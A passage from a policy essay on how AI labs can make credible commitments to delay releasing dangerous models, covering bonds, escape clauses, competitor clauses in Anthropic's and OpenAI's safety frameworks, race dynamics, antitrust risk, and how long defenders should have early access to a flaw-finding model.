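If reputation is not enough, a lab can add a penalty for breaking its promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that giving up options can strengthen a negotiator, because freedom "may be freedom to capitulate". He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Raising his offer would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

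The lab could similarly post a bond of 200 that it forfeits if it releases the model before the safeguards are ready. Breaking the promise would then cost 700, more than the 600 it costs to wait with a rival on the market, so the promise holds again. A bond that works costs the lab little, because the lab gets its money back if it keeps its word.

The lab may still hesitate to commit, because it doesn't know how much it will lose by waiting. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives this kind of uncertainty as a main reason why governments avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. A government loses more by abandoning a stronger commitment.

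A bond also needs a clear trigger. Schelling observed that when a threat depends on a vague limit and carrying it out would hurt both sides, both will prefer to decide that nobody has crossed the limit. He thought people who give way look for a "rationalized reinterpretation" of what they promised. A lab that has promised "adequate" safeguards can easily find one. Schelling advised tying an agreement to something observable, even if that is only a rough substitute for what the parties care about.

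### Handing over the decision

A lab could also let someone with different priorities decide when to release a model. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can benefit from a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so average inflation falls. But the banker also lets employment vary too much after a large shock to the economy. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

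Suppose releasing the model early would do 900 of harm to other people, in addition to the 100 the lab bears. A chief executive who considers only the lab weighs 600 for release against 500 for waiting, and releases the model. A safety officer who counts all the harm weighs 600 against 1,400 and waits. An officer who counted the harm twice would weigh 600 against 2,400, and would wait even if waiting did more damage than release.

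The arrangement works only if the chief executive cannot overrule the officer. In 2023, according to Bloomberg, Google staff who reviewed Bard's risks judged it not ready, and the head of their group overruled them. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, raised a similar objection to contracts between governments and central banks. A government that is tempted to create inflation may also be tempted not to enforce the contract, so such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. A later reply, *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, accepts this where new information would not change the best policy, but argues that delegation does add credibility where a policymaker has to balance credibility against flexibility. Release decisions usually require that balance, because labs keep learning about their models.

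### A way out at a price

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann combined Rogoff's strict central banker with an escape clause, a provision that lets someone depart from a promise in stated circumstances, usually with a penalty. The government can dismiss the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In normal times the penalty is too high, and the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker accommodates the shock to avoid dismissal.

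Now suppose the cost of waiting for the lab's safeguards rises to 1,500 in total, perhaps because attackers are using a rival's model and the withheld model would help defenders repair the damage. A bond of 200 no longer deters the lab, because breaking the promise costs it only 700. It releases the model and loses its reputation. If the lab could not break its promise, it would have to wait, even though waiting costs 1,500 and an early release would do only 1,000 of harm.

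An escape clause might let the lab release early if it pays 600 into a fund for the people the release could harm. Using the clause costs the lab 700, including its own share of the harm, so it still waits when a rival launches but releases the model in the emergency. Its reputation survives if the public accepts that it has followed its own rules.

The table shows the total cost to the lab and everyone else. It leaves out the bond and the fee because someone else receives what the lab pays.

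| Arrangement | No rival | Rival launches | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Release: 1,000 | Release: 1,000 | Release: 1,000 |
| Promise backed by reputation | Wait: 200 | Release: 1,400 | Release: 1,400 |
| Promise with a bond of 200 | Wait: 200 | Wait: 600 | Release: 1,400 |
| Unbreakable promise | Wait: 200 | Wait: 600 | Wait: 1,500 |
| Promise with an escape clause at 600 | Wait: 200 | Wait: 600 | Release: 1,000 |

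The escape clause does at least as well as every other arrangement in every column, but the result depends on the fee. If the fee were below 500, the lab would use the clause whenever a rival launched, and if it were above 1,400, the lab would never use it. Whoever sets the fee has to guess these limits in advance.

The table also counts the lab's losses as losses to society, which favors the lab. If the 1,500 were revenue from customers who had moved to a rival, much of it would be the rival's gain. An early release would then do 1,000 of harm, 900 of it to other people, to prevent a much smaller loss to society. The lab would pay the fee as willingly as in a real emergency, so an escape clause also has to specify when the lab may use it.

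An escape clause can cause problems if people expect the lab to use it. Economists studying Europe's adjustable exchange rates before the euro found that a system with an escape clause could turn out much worse than permanently fixed rates. At a lab, engineers who expected an early release might work more slowly on the safeguards, and the longer delay would make the escape clause more attractive.

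### Renegotiation

A penalty works only if somebody will insist on it. Suppose a rival has launched and the lab's bond of 200 is in force. The lab plans to wait, at a cost of 600, and the bondholder will receive nothing. If the bondholder canceled the bond, the lab could release the model at a cost of 500 and save 100. The lab could offer the bondholder 50 to cancel, which would leave both better off, and the people who would suffer the other 900 of harm would have no say in the deal.

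Schelling noticed this weakness in his own example, where the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party would probably accept, since it gets nothing if the buyer keeps to his price. Schelling suggested making the bet with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much. He also imagined institutions that specialize in holding such commitments and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

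Another solution is to choose a bondholder who would suffer from the release. Someone facing the 900 of harm would want at least 900 to cancel the bond, but the lab would offer at most 100.

A commitment device fails if everyone who can enforce it would rather waive it. This can happen when a lab's directors, investors and employees all own shares and would profit from an early release. A government may also be an unreliable enforcer if it wants its country's labs to stay ahead. Anthropic was able to remove its promise to pause without the agreement of any customer or government.

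### What happens in practice

Economists have tested commitment devices mainly on individuals. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a working paper published the next year as *Commitment Devices*, reviews the evidence and distinguishes hard commitments, which carry material penalties or rewards, from soft ones, where failure has mainly psychological consequences.

Hard commitments can work, but most people decline them. A bank in the Philippines offered customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Only 28 percent opened one, but after a year the whole group offered the account had increased its savings at the bank by about 80 percent compared with a control group. In another Philippine study, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a urine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed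 up, but those who did were considerably more likely to quit, and the effect persisted six months after they could withdraw their money.

Soft commitments can also work. In Save More Tomorrow, an American retirement plan, employees agreed in advance to save more whenever their pay rose. They could leave at any time without penalty, but at one firm more than 85 percent of participants were still in the plan at their fourth raise. The plan relied on inertia, since employees had to act to leave it. A lab could also use inertia by keeping a model withheld until named people approve its release, rather than setting a launch date that someone has to cancel.

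The results for students with three assignments due over three weeks are perhaps the most relevant to labs that write their own rules. Students who could set their own binding deadlines did better than students with only a final deadline, but those whose instructors imposed evenly spaced deadlines did best.

Many commitments fail even with a penalty. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, describes a review which found that often more than half of the people who adopted a commitment device did not follow through, and that many of them incurred the penalty. Bryan and colleagues illustrate one way this can happen with a runner who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a training session. If running turns out to be unpleasant enough, she walks anyway and loses the money. The same would happen to the lab if its bond were only 50. With a rival on the market, waiting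 would cost 600 and breaking the promise 550, so the lab would release the model and forfeit the bond.

The runner may also have been wrong to commit herself, since she knows more about the pain once she is running. A lab may similarly learn during the wait that its model is safer or more dangerous than it thought.

These experiments are only a rough guide to what companies will do. Bryan and colleagues excluded commitments meant to influence other people, but labs make promises partly to influence recruits, governments and rivals. A company can also weigh the consequences of breaking a promise more calmly than a smoker can.

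### Labs are not central banks

Central banks are the standard example of successful commitment, but they have advantages that labs lack. In many countries the law protects a central bank's independence, and politicians who want to change the law usually have to do so in public. Labs write and interpret their own safety policies and can amend them when they like. A central bank also doesn't lose customers to a competitor when it keeps inflation low.

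Inflation is easy to measure, and the public can compare it with a target. The chance that someone will defeat a model's safeguards and cause a disaster is much harder to measure. Disasters are rare, so a careless lab may go years without one, and a careful lab may still have one through bad luck. Barro and Gordon considered a milder version of this problem, in which inflation depends partly on luck. The public then withdraws its trust whenever inflation passes a critical level, so it sometimes punishes a government that kept its word.

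A lab also knows more about its models than outsiders do, which is a reason to give it some freedom. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank with private information about the economy. A strict rule keeps the bank from using that information, while complete freedom lets it give in to temptation. A lab's private information matters at least as much, but it includes the test results outsiders would need to judge whether the lab was using its freedom well.

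The theory may even be too optimistic about labs. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model wants what is best for society and still makes choices that leave society worse off. A lab also answers to shareholders and bears only part of the harm its models do to others.

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum argues that a central bank that understands the temptation to inflate can resist it without a commitment device, while still responding to recessions. Labs can likewise hold back a model without one. Anthropic kept its first Claude off the market in 2022 although no published promise required it to, but released it after ChatGPT appeared. Some labs may have the resolve to wait even after a rival launches, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones until that happens.

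## Should a rival's release count as a reason to release?

If a lab withholds a model to prevent harm and a rival then releases an equally dangerous one, the lab has less reason to keep waiting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all allowed for this in their safety policies through competitor clauses, which change a developer's obligations according to what rivals do. Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on how much harm a second dangerous model adds and who estimates it.

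### The argument from marginal risk

Suppose a lab is withholding a model because it could help criminals break into hospital computers, and a rival releases a model that can do the same. Criminals can now use the rival's model, so withholding the lab's model no longer stops them. On this argument, the marginal risk of releasing it (the harm the release would add) is close to zero. Meanwhile, hospitals that would use the model for defense can't, and the lab loses customers and influence to a company that took less care. The lab concludes that it should release its model, preferably with better safeguards than the rival's.

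A rival's release is sometimes a good reason to release. After Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in 2022, OpenAI's waitlist for DALL·E 2 could do little to prevent abusive images. But a rival's release counts as a reason only if several things are true at once.

A rival's release counts as a reason to release only if the rival's model is as capable as the lab's at the dangerous task. A rival's model may match the lab's in a general ranking and still be much worse at finding security flaws.

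A rival's release is also a reason to release only if the same people can use both models. In the spring of 2026 only selected organizations had Mythos Preview, so its launch gave other labs no good reason to sell a similar model to everyone. The rival's model also has to stay available. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, but US export controls blocked access to it in mid-June. A lab that had released a dangerous model before the block because Fable 5 was public would soon have lost its justification.

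A rival's release counts as a reason to release only if the rival's safeguards are no better than the lab's. If the rival's safeguards stop nearly every attacker, the public effectively cannot get the dangerous ability from the rival's model, and a poorly guarded model from the lab would be the first to provide it.

Finally, a second supplier must add no harm of its own. Suppose the rival's safeguards fail against 20 percent of determined attackers, and the lab's against only 10 percent. If everyone who defeats the lab's safeguards can also defeat the rival's, the lab's release adds no successful attackers. But if success against one is independent of success against the other, 28 percent of attackers will get past at least one of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The lab's release then lets 8 more attackers in every hundred succeed, even though its safeguards fail half as often as the rival's. The true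 increase is probably between 0 and 8, since skilled attackers will tend to do well against both.

The argument for releasing a model because a rival has done so hardly applies when the risk is loss of control. A rival's uncontrollable model does not make the lab's own model any safer, and releasing a second such model adds another chance of disaster.

The point about influence is also weaker than it looks. Customers who value safety may switch to the lab's better-guarded model, taking some revenue from the rival. But the rival's model stays on the market, and attackers have no reason to stop using it, since its safeguards are weaker.

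### The falling baseline

If every lab may cite the others' releases to justify its own, standards can fall even though no lab takes a large step. Suppose three labs start with safeguards that block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each considers a drop of two too small to matter. The first could release a model that blocks 97, the second could then release one that blocks 95, and the third one that blocks 93.

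| Release | Dangerous requests blocked, per 100 | The lab's justification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99 | |
| Lab A | 97 | Only two fewer than B and C |
| Lab B | 95 | Only two fewer than A |
| Lab C | 93 | Only two fewer than B |
| Lab A's next model | 91 | Only two fewer than C |

After four releases, nine dangerous requests in every hundred get through instead of one. OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 version with the previous one had the same weakness, but here different companies make the releases, so none feels responsible for the total increase. If the labs had compared every release with the original 99 percent of dangerous requests blocked, they would all have had to stop at 97 percent.

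The lab that makes the comparison also gains from a favorable result. It can test a rival's public product but cannot see most of the monitoring and account checks behind that product, so it may mistake a lack of published evidence for a lack of safeguards. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic, under its old policy, would be tempted to understate the risk its own models added. The same concern applies to any lab with a competitor clause.

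### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, nearly ruled out treating a rival's release as a reason to release. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. The baseline could change if defenses improved or dangerous information spread, but not because of other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated aim was to avoid a race to the bottom. It also promised to manage its finances so it could support a pause.

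Anthropic made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". It could imagine loosening its rules substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

The exception in version 2.0, of October 2024, was much wider. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track" to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. A forecast could therefore be enough. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic's model no longer had to help against it. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models,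 and to press the US government for regulation. The board still had to approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments.

Anthropic still used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous, comparing what novices could do toward building weapons with the model and with the online resources of 2023. But its standard for safeguards required it to show that attackers were unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools". That passage did not specify whether those tools included rivals' models. If they did, Anthropic could have met the standard more easily as those models became more dangerous, without invoking the exception.

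Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has reversed its earlier approach and started from modest obligations. An appendix to version 3.4 (2026) lists three situations in which the company would do more. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
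|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
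| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's two duties to delay don't cover the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Each duty also applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence that its conditions are met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, so it is free to go ahead when it is uncertain about its rivals.

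Even the definition of a highly capable model is open to dispute, since Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold without concluding that any single model had crossed it. A model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking would not meet the definition.

Anthropic covers marginal risk separately, in the rules for its Risk Reports. If it finds that the risk across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because of rivals' models, it must compare its models with theirs and explain how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it by themselves.

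This gives the trust more power than it had in 2024, when the board only had to consult it before changing the policy. But Anthropic does not define a "major" role, and the people who want to go ahead will probably be the first to judge whether the argument played one. The approval also applies to a report that comes out every three to six months, while a competitor's launch may call for a decision within days.

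### OpenAI's clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards in one area of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim.

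Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision when OpenAI published it, but it is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception. Under it, Lab B in the three-lab example would have had to block more than 97 of every 100 requests, so the fall would have stopped after one step. Its weakness is that the least careful developer still sets the limit. If a fourth company released a model that blocked only 60, the requirement to be more protective would allow the others to drop to 61. Only OpenAI's own judgment of what "meaningfully" increases risk would then prevent that drop.

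The framework's wording is also looser than OpenAI's summary in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In the summary, the provision applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself covers rivals that "develop or release" one, so an unreleased model could be enough.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the provision. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. A dangerous launch elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment.

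In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it would revise the framework, after finding preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not mention the competitor provision. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. It did not make either step conditional on what rivals did.

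### Two kinds of race

Whether labs need competitor clauses depends partly on what kind of race they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited. In an assurance game, a lab prefers to wait if it is sure the other will wait too. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of two labs.

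| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 4 |
| The lab releases, the rival waits | 4 | 3 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 |
| The lab waits, the rival releases | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in whether releasing alone is better than waiting together. A lab that thinks mainly about market share will probably prefer to release alone. A lab that fears its own model, or expects a disaster to bring harsh regulation, may prefer that they all wait.

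In the assurance game, the lab's decision depends on the probability *p* that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 4*p* on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the lab should wait if *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing is worth one point more than waiting, whatever the value of *p*.

The more rivals a lab has, the less confident it can be that all of them will wait. If one release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting, and each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of waiting, the chance that three rivals all wait is 51 percent, just enough to justify the lab waiting too. With four rivals, the chance drops to 41 percent, and the lab should release.

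*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) draws on two earlier studies of such races. In one, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe a race to the bottom on safety as a problem in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each believes it would do better by defecting. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which corresponds to *p*, and the others correspond to the four outcomes in the table. For example, if waiting alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because customers rewarded caution, the lab would need to be only one-third confident that its rival would also wait.

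The other study, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. More teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. This counts against competitor clauses that require labs to watch how close their rivals are. Information about rivals' precautions is more likely to help.

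We cannot tell from the labs' behavior which game they are playing, because in both games a lab that expects its rivals to release will release too. In either game, a competitor clause can deter a rival from releasing. A rival that knows the lab will follow at once cannot expect to have the market to itself, so it would get 1 from releasing instead of the 3 or 4 it would get if both waited. This is a good argument for being willing to respond, but if the deterrent fails, the public faces two dangerous models instead of one.

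### Conditional pledges

A competitor clause can also commit a lab to more restraint in response to what rivals do. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily halt its own development if it could reliably check that other developers near the frontier were doing the same. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI made an older and more unusual pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

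Both pledges let the company that made them judge whether their conditions are met. OpenAI decides which projects share its values, and Anthropic can dispute who is near the frontier or whether a pause is verifiable. The pledges would be useful in an assurance game, where each lab mainly needs confidence in the others, but in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would still gain by breaking its word.

Many people at the labs seem to want such an arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that became necessary.

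The verification a pledge needs depends on what the labs promise to delay. Anyone can see whether a model is on general release. Trusted access is harder to observe, since a program for vetted users can grow until it resembles a public launch. Training and internal deployment are almost invisible from outside. A pledge to delay only general release would be the easiest to enforce, but it would leave the risks of internal use in place. Labs also need to learn of violations quickly, because a lab that expects to discover a rival's violation months later has more reason to release first.

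### Antitrust law

Joint delay may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could be one. Section 1 does not forbid a company from deciding on its own to delay a product.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so by itself for safety.

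The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

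These are allegations, and a court may decide that public agreement with an essay is not a contract to restrain trade. But the case still gives lawyers a reason to dislike pledges like "we will wait if you wait", which can look like an invitation to agree. A clause like "we may release if you release" is less likely to cause legal trouble because it leads to more competition. The law may therefore discourage competitor clauses that would help labs wait, but not those that make release easier.

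Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, and suggests legislation modeled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing, along with guidance from regulators. Without such changes, labs can still reduce their antitrust risk by setting their release conditions independently. An outside body could also tell each lab only whether the others had met a published standard, without passing on their plans or test results. This would limit the exchange of sensitive information, including the details of rivals' capabilities that *Racing to the Precipice* warns about, but an agreement to delay release could still be illegal.

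### What a competitor clause should specify

A defensible clause should first define the event that triggers it. It should apply only after a rival's model has been on general release for a stated period, such as 30 days, so that the lab does not respond to a launch that the rival soon reverses. A rival's announcement, limited launch or expected progress should not be enough.

The clause should also name the ability that made the lab withhold its model, and require a comparison of that ability in both models with their safeguards on. Testers should check how many attackers would succeed only because they had a second model to try. Someone who does not gain from the release should make the comparison, or at least have the power to reject it. Anthropic's requirement for approval by its board and trust is a start, but would be more convincing if it covered every release that depended on marginal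 risk.

When a lab withholds a model, it should set a minimum level of protection that no rival's behavior can lower. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than its rival is a sensible addition to this minimum but should not replace it. The clause should apply only to misuse, because a rival's model does not reduce the danger of the lab losing control of its own.

Finally, the lab should announce that it is using the clause, and should restore the original safeguards if the rival withdraws or repairs its model. Neither Anthropic's 2024 exception nor OpenAI's 2025 exception requires the lab to restore them, so a rival's temporary lapse could permanently lower the standard. A lab cannot restore safeguards on a model once it has published the weights, so a competitor clause should not apply to such a release unless the rival has also published its weights.

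## How long should defenders have a model before everyone else?

If a model is dangerous because it finds security flaws, its developer can give it to defenders first and to everyone else later. The release condition is then that a certain time has passed. Anthropic gave defenders such a window with Mythos Preview but never said how long it would last. In July 2026 a group of researchers calculated how long it should be, using a mathematical model that builds on the deadlines security researchers already set for software makers.

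### Why flaws have deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually tells the vendor privately, then publishes the details after a fixed time, traditionally 90 days. Publishing at once would tell attackers about the flaw before a patch existed, but never publishing would give the vendor little reason to hurry, since its users suffer most of the harm from an attack. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and found that a deadline between the two is best for society because it makes vendors patch sooner.

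A disclosure deadline protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw first, and AI has made them more likely to. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too. Anthropic will therefore allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for flaws in widely used software, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). It has also stopped giving vendors an extra 30 days to distribute a patch, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

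Vendors told Project Zero that if it suddenly shortened its deadlines, they might fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that didn't, or stop trying to meet deadlines they thought impossible.

### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Disclosure rules control who knows about a flaw. If anyone with a strong model can find the flaw, the defenders' head start depends more on who has the model, which the lab decides, than on these rules. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the lab's decision as a game with three players.

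The lab moves first by choosing a window, *W*, the number of weeks in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* is zero, the lab releases the model to both at once. The lab can also impose an embargo, keeping the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

The defender and the attacker can each try one step per week on one flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit by studying it. About 11 percent of users install the patch each week, so it takes another nine weeks to protect everyone.

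An attack does one unit of harm if no users have the patch, and less as more of them install it. The lab chooses the window that maximizes

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*

where *u* is the defender's welfare (mainly the expected harm, counted as a negative number) and *c* is what each week of delay costs the lab. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backward from the last week for every possible window, assuming that both sides always make their best move, and then pick the window with the highest *U*.

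### The race in weeks

The model needs the probability that each step succeeds in a given week, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results and system cards.

| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
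| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks, plus one week to ship the patch, for a total of about 10.2 weeks, so the attacker usually wins. But if the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attack takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks, and the defender is faster on average.

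Averages don't show how much chance affects the outcome, so the last column below shows how often the defender would ship a patch before the attacker had an exploit. Landolt and colleagues do not report these percentages, but they follow from the same rates for a single flaw if the window lasts until either the patch or the exploit is ready.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's average | Defender's average | Patch ships first |
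|---|---|---|---|
| Both (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 25% |
| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 38% |
| Defender only (early access) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 49% |

Early access roughly doubles the defender's chance of winning compared with public release, but the defender still loses about half the time.

The attacker's shorter list of steps, which Landolt and colleagues give as the reason for its advantage, can't be the whole explanation. By their rates, a defender would finish sooner than an attacker (34.7 weeks against 39.3) if both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attacker moved ahead because models improved proportionally more at writing exploits than at writing patches. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 0.04 to 0.26, and the chance of writing a patch from 0.09 to 0.31. If later models improve more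 at patching, defenders might need a shorter window or none.

### The best window

Since the rates are uncertain, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four steps from one model to a stronger one. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on the step. It did best for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For that step, the median early-access window with one flaw was 12 weeks, and most draws gave between 9 and 15 weeks.

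With two flaws, the best window for the same step was 24 weeks. The frequency of attacks fell by about a fifth, from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. The defender's welfare rose by 3.48, equivalent to preventing about three and a half weeks of attacks on users without a patch.

These windows are longer than the ten weeks a defender needs to ship a patch because users take time to install it. After 12 weeks, a patch that shipped on the average schedule would have reached only about a fifth of users. A second flaw lengthens the window because the defender can work on only one flaw each week, while the attacker can start doing damage with either.

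The game has one defender and at most three flaws, but Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, and in reality many defenders work at the same time. The window should therefore depend on how many flaws each defender has to fix. A large company may have enough engineers to keep up, while a volunteer who maintains a popular open-source library may not.

### When waiting costs more

Landolt and colleagues could not observe how much a lab loses by delaying release, so they tried a range of values and used 0.05 per week for their main results. At that value, the lab's loss from a week of delay is one-twentieth of the harm from a week of attacks on unprotected users. As the loss per week rises, the best period of defender-only access gets shorter in steps.

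Competition can lead a lab to shorten defenders' early access even when they need as much time as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first four weeks of early access prevent harm worth 0.8, the next four 0.5, the next four 0.3 and the next four 0.1. If each week of delay causes a loss of 0.05, four weeks cause a loss of 0.2, so the lab should end early access after 12 weeks. If a rival launches a similar product and the loss doubles to 0.1 per week, the lab should end it after 8 weeks. If the loss triples to 0.15, the lab should end it after 4.

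The lab in the game also counts the defender's welfare in full, which a company might not do. A lab that gave that welfare half as much weight would choose the same window as if delay cost twice as much. Landolt and colleagues accept that a lab's preferred window may therefore be shorter than the best one for society.

A rival lab can also shorten the useful window by giving attackers a better model. The game doesn't account for this because it has only one lab, so attackers keep the old model until that lab releases a better one. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is roughly the level the game assumes attackers have. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored higher than Fable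 5 on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai planned to give selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. At the rates used in the game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks just to find a flaw. But a rival can release its own model before a longer window ends. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for 168 days, the window would have ended on September 22, but Z.ai planned to publish its weights on August 28. Waiting past that date would have protected fewer people, though a test of finding known flaws is weak evidence of how well a model writes exploits.

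A commentary in Lawfare described keeping dangerous models from bad actors as an "unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on better security. This is a good argument against relying on a permanent embargo, but a weaker one against a defender window, which gives defenders time to improve their security first, on the assumption that attackers will eventually get such a model.

### The actual 63 days

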